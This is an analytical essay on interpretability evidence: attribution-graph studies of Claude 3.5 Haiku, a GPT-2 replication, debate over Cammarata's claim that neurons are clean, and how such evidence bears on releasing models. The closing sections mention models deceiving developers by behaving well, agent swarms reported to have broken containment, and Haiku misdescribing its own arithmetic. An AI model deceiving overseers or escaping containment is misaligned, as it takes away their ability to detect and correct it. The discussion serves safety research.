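Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suited "habit". The researchers then suppressed the features for both words and strengthened a feature for "green" at each position in turn. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. This is a useful control because a feature that simply made "green" more likely wherever it was active should have changed the final word from other positions too.

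To test whether the effect held beyond one couplet, they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The scoring may have been a little generous, since one line printed as a success for "rabbit" ends in "timid hare".

The injections show that Haiku can write towards a word the researchers supply. The evidence that it normally plans is weaker, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They can't tell whether Haiku didn't plan the other half or their transcoder lacked features for the planned words.

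### One mechanism in three languages

In a third case study, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku, in English, French and Chinese, for the opposite of "small". They claim that Haiku finds the answer with features shared across languages and uses separate features to choose the language of the output.

The interventions changed one part at a time. Replacing the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt produced a suitable synonym in all three languages. Replacing the features for "small" with features for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the features that detect the language changed the language of the answer.

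The synonym swap needed unnaturally large activations. The researchers applied the features at six times their activation on the English prompt, and the answer changed only once the multiple reached about four. At that strength the model may be in a state that ordinary text never produces. The published diagrams also make the three circuits look more alike than they are. Of the 27 features in the shared parts, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

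The antonym features seem to work partly by changing where attention heads attend, which graphs with frozen attention can't show. Lindsey and colleagues call this a kind of counterexample to their method.

### From selected graphs to general claims

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were successes, which they describe as existence proofs and a biased sample. They say even these capture only a small fraction of Haiku's mechanisms.

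If Haiku planned this rhyme, that one case is enough to prove that it can plan rhymes. But only a quarter of prompts produce readable graphs, and the mechanism may be simplest on those prompts, so we can't infer from them how Haiku usually works. Running the method on more prompts wouldn't fix this if the unreadable graphs were still excluded.

Two further experiments went beyond single graphs. In the first, the researchers collected paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and measured how many active features a paragraph shared with its translation:

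overlap = features active in both texts / features active in either

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also measured how many of the same features were active in Claude 3.5 Haiku when it read a paragraph and its translation, using unrelated paragraphs in the same pair of languages as a baseline. Features near the start and end of the model were mostly specific to one language, while features in the middle were much more often shared. This evidence is observational, but it covers ordinary text and doesn't depend on which attribution graphs were chosen for study. The overlap was also greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese, so results from a small model may not carry over to a larger one.

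The second experiment followed a feature from the study of addition, active when Haiku adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The feature is also active in astronomical tables, spreadsheets and academic references. One reference cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began the year after 1959, so the volume's year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Haiku predicted 1998. The feature's label was based on simple sums, so this result on a reference is better evidence for the label than the same result on another sum would have been.

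### A replication on GPT-2 small

Outsiders can try the same method on models whose weights are public. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features trained on GPT-2 small. The team tested it on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 11. Earlier work had found individual neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it.

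The new graph was partly consistent with that work. Most of the influence ran from the "11" to the final position, and several influential features were active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. One of them also responded to a later date in Roman numerals.

The disagreement appeared when the team varied the starting year over about 100 prompts. The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted late years regardless of the starting year, so it would support "62" even for a war that began in 1790. The earlier neurons had adjusted to the starting year. Another feature had an effect only for starting years from 06 to 14, promoting answers from about 10 to 30 and suppressing larger ones. The team hypothesises that many similar features exist.

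If so, a graph for 1711 shows only the part of the mechanism that handles years near 11, so it can't show on its own how the model compares two years in general. The study is also limited as a check on causal claims. The team calculated each feature's direct effect on every possible answer, ignoring how later components respond, and picked the features they discuss by hand.

### Neurons with one main job

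The case for training transcoders rests on the belief that single neurons are too muddled to interpret. Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped establish that belief, challenged it in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls an informal essay and a working hypothesis. He argues that most neurons in large modern models have one main function and that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples of muddled neurons.

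The best-known of these is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. According to the article, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

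Cammarata's alternative to superposition is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron begins with one meaning and gains related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He attributes much of the remaining difficulty in interpreting neurons to poor tools and old architectures. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He estimates that 99–100% are with newer architectural features and the same size and training data.

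The figures for language models come from samples and audits:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, in 2023 | 1.7% of neurons interpreted |
| GPT-2 XL, in 2026 | About 70% of 500 random neurons have one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | About 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |

A neuron in Qwen3-32B multiplies two numbers, so its activation can be positive or negative. Each direction is called a pole. The GPT-2 XL figures appear in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. The Qwen figures come from a preliminary audit that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his blog, thezvi. He warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models and use different standards for counting a neuron as understood.

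Random sampling improves on hand-chosen examples. With 500 neurons, the sampling error on an estimate of 70% is about 4 percentage points either way. Deciding what counts as one job adds much more uncertainty.

Cammarata would treat a neuron with two or three related meanings as a single neuron with a few grouped meanings. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks this definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still have more than one meaning.

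A sympathetic commentary on the blog Hyperdimensional unintentionally shows why this matters. It describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests that the neuron detects things manufactured in Italy. Someone free to choose any category after seeing the examples can usually find one that fits. The explanation becomes convincing only when it correctly predicts something new, such as the neuron's response to Italian products that nobody had yet tested.

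One of Cammarata's examples is a neuron in a frontier language model that mostly responded to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and some web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns text into apparently random characters. Nobody looking for examples of "pr" would have picked those addresses, but when he decoded them, they contained words with "pr".

### Describing a neuron and changing it

In November, Goodfire published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. They group a neuron's activity into modes according to the other components involved, and use random directions as a baseline. They then test whether a written description helps to recognise text that activates the neuron, predict how strongly the neuron activates, identify its mode, and write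 new text that activates it.

These tests guard against explanations that fit only the examples they were based on, because a vague or invented category should predict badly on new text. They don't show what a neuron contributes to the output, since later layers may not use its activation.

The *Neuron Persona Library* reports an intervention experiment on a model with 442,368 neurons. The experimenters pushed each neuron's activation up and then down, and each time asked the model "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

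The experiment covers every neuron rather than a selection of interesting ones. But it uses only one question, and a neuron that makes the model answer as a pirate when pushed may play no part in how the model normally describes itself. Researchers would also need to try equally large pushes in random directions to know how much of the 3.9% is specific to neurons. The two kinds of evidence would be much stronger together if researchers first used a neuron's description to predict what pushing it would do and then checked the prediction on many prompts.

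Neurons have an advantage over learned features because they are parts of the model itself. They leave no reconstruction error, and two researchers who study the same model will study the same neurons, whereas autoencoders of different sizes yield different sets of features. Cammarata also argues that each explained neuron constrains what its neighbours can be doing, so the work should get easier as more neurons are explained.

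Critics doubt that the map would be enough. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, includes two of their replies. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works.

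Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% almost certainly measure different things. Someone might know the main function of nine neurons in ten and still have almost no idea how they combine to produce a particular answer. Nanda makes a similar objection. He told IBTimes UK's readers, in effect, that the work was interesting but didn't change the big picture, and Hindustan Times reports that he worries it will be hard to guarantee that an account of a neuron is complete. In the newspaper's example, a neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

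OpenAI employees were much more enthusiastic, and one thought the essay might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. thezvi's view is between the two camps, calling it good work that changes how people should think about neurons but doesn't mean interpretability will soon be solved.

### Closed weights and short-lived models

The studies differ greatly in how widely they tested their claims and in who can repeat them:

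| Evidence | Intervention | Main control | Extent of the test | Who can repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step recall, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress and swap features | Features for the other step stay the same | One main prompt, with features borrowed from others | Anthropic |
| Rhyme planning, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress and inject planned words | Same push at other positions | One couplet in detail, 25 poems for injection | Anthropic |
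| Antonyms, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Swap operation, word or language | Same swap in other languages | Three prompts | Anthropic |
| Year comparison, GPT-2 small | None | Neurons found in earlier work | One prompt for the graph, about 100 for its features | Anyone |
| Neuron descriptions, GPT-2 XL | None for the 70% figure | Random choice of neurons | 500 neurons | Anyone |

Anthropic published interactive versions of its graphs, so outsiders can check whether a simple diagram fairly summarizes the graph behind it. That doesn't test whether the graph describes Haiku accurately. Outsiders can send Haiku new couplets and see what it writes, but without the weights they can't suppress "rabbit" at the line break.

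Outside researchers can't settle the questions that matter most for these claims, because only Anthropic can run the necessary experiments on Haiku. A sceptic might want to inject the same words into 1,000 poems, use random directions of equal strength, or let attention respond to the intervention. Anthropic's researchers have been open about the method's known weaknesses, but that doesn't replace an independent search for others.

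The GPT-2 study, a replication on an open model, could show that the method finds sensible features when other researchers use it. A complete failure would have been a reason to doubt the method. The study's success is little evidence that Haiku plans rhymes, because GPT-2 small is a much weaker model and might not plan at all.

Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including the open model Kimi K3. Other groups with enough computing power can therefore check his claims at near the scale of commercial systems, though not on the closed models that developers sell.

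Even developers may not have good evidence about a model until they have replaced it, if they release models every few months. The Haiku study came out five months after the model did. It relied on a transcoder trained for that one model, and a successor needs a new transcoder, new labels and new interventions. Researchers can use old findings as hypotheses about the new model, but they have reason to test them again, because Haiku and the smaller model differed in how far languages share features.

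### Raising an alarm and giving reassurance

Safety decisions need evidence about the model that is about to be released. Newsroom America links the interest in Cammarata's essay to a summer in which swarms of agents built by leading firms broke containment, often without the firms noticing. Hyperdimensional describes people's hope for a near-perfect brain scan that would run all the time and catch a deployed model being deceptive.

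Developers can't learn how a model computed an answer by asking it. After answering 36 + 59, Haiku explained that it had added the final digits, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features in this conversation as in the plain sum, so Haiku had described the method taught in schools and not the separate paths it had used.

Evidence from inside a model can justify a warning more easily than reassurance, because finding one harmful mechanism is enough for a warning. If researchers find features for deceiving the user, and suppressing them stops the deception, the developer has a reason to hold back the model even if nobody understands the rest of it. To reassure the developer, researchers would have to show that no such mechanism exists anywhere in the model, including in the parts they can't interpret.

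A positive result from a detection method can be much stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a harmful mechanism, and that a method flags 25% of these and 1% of the harmless models. It flags 25 harmful models and 9 harmless ones, so a flag raises the chance that a model is harmful from 10% to 74%. Of the 966 models it doesn't flag, 75 are harmful, so passing the test lowers the chance only from 10% to 7.8%.

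| Harmful models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Chance of harm after a flag | Chance of harm without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | 74% | 7.8% |
| 25% | 10% | 22% | 8.5% |
| 90% | 1% | 91% | 1.1% |

Evidence for a warning can leave out most of the model, but it still needs good controls, as the second row shows. An apparent mechanism could be a pathway that is active only because of the patch, or an effect that a scrambled control would also produce. If the method often flags harmless models, a flag is much weaker evidence of a problem, and developers may start to ignore it.

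How strong the evidence must be also depends on what the developer does next. A 22% chance of serious harm may easily justify another week of tests, but it is a weaker reason to abandon a model.

The third row supports the view that internal evidence can reassure after all. Nobody demands certainty from other safety tests, and a method that caught nine in ten harmful models would be valuable. Barez and colleagues point out that the usual alternatives, such as safety training and attempts to provoke bad behaviour, can fail when a model behaves well to deceive its developers. Internal evidence, though imperfect, might still reveal something that those methods miss.

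But someone needs to know that the detection rate is 90% and not 25%, and no current study of a deployed model measures it. Researchers felt that they had learned something from attribution graphs on a quarter of prompts, but that isn't a detection rate. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the main risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety, and a developer who treated an unflagged model as safe would be making that mistake.

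Cammarata proposes mapping the whole network and then looking for whatever matters. He expects deception to consist of smaller parts that researchers won't recognise in advance, so he thinks a search for a single "deception" feature could miss it. If he is right, failing to find such a feature today is also less reassuring. In a model with a million neuron poles, a map missing 2–4% of them would leave tens of thousands unexplained. Even a well-described neuron can have a rare second use. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that occasionally handles "tornado".

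Researchers can estimate a detection rate by planting harmful mechanisms and counting how many an independent team finds, as they do in auditing games. The estimate will be too high if planted mechanisms are easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training. The developer of a closed model also decides who can take part in these tests.
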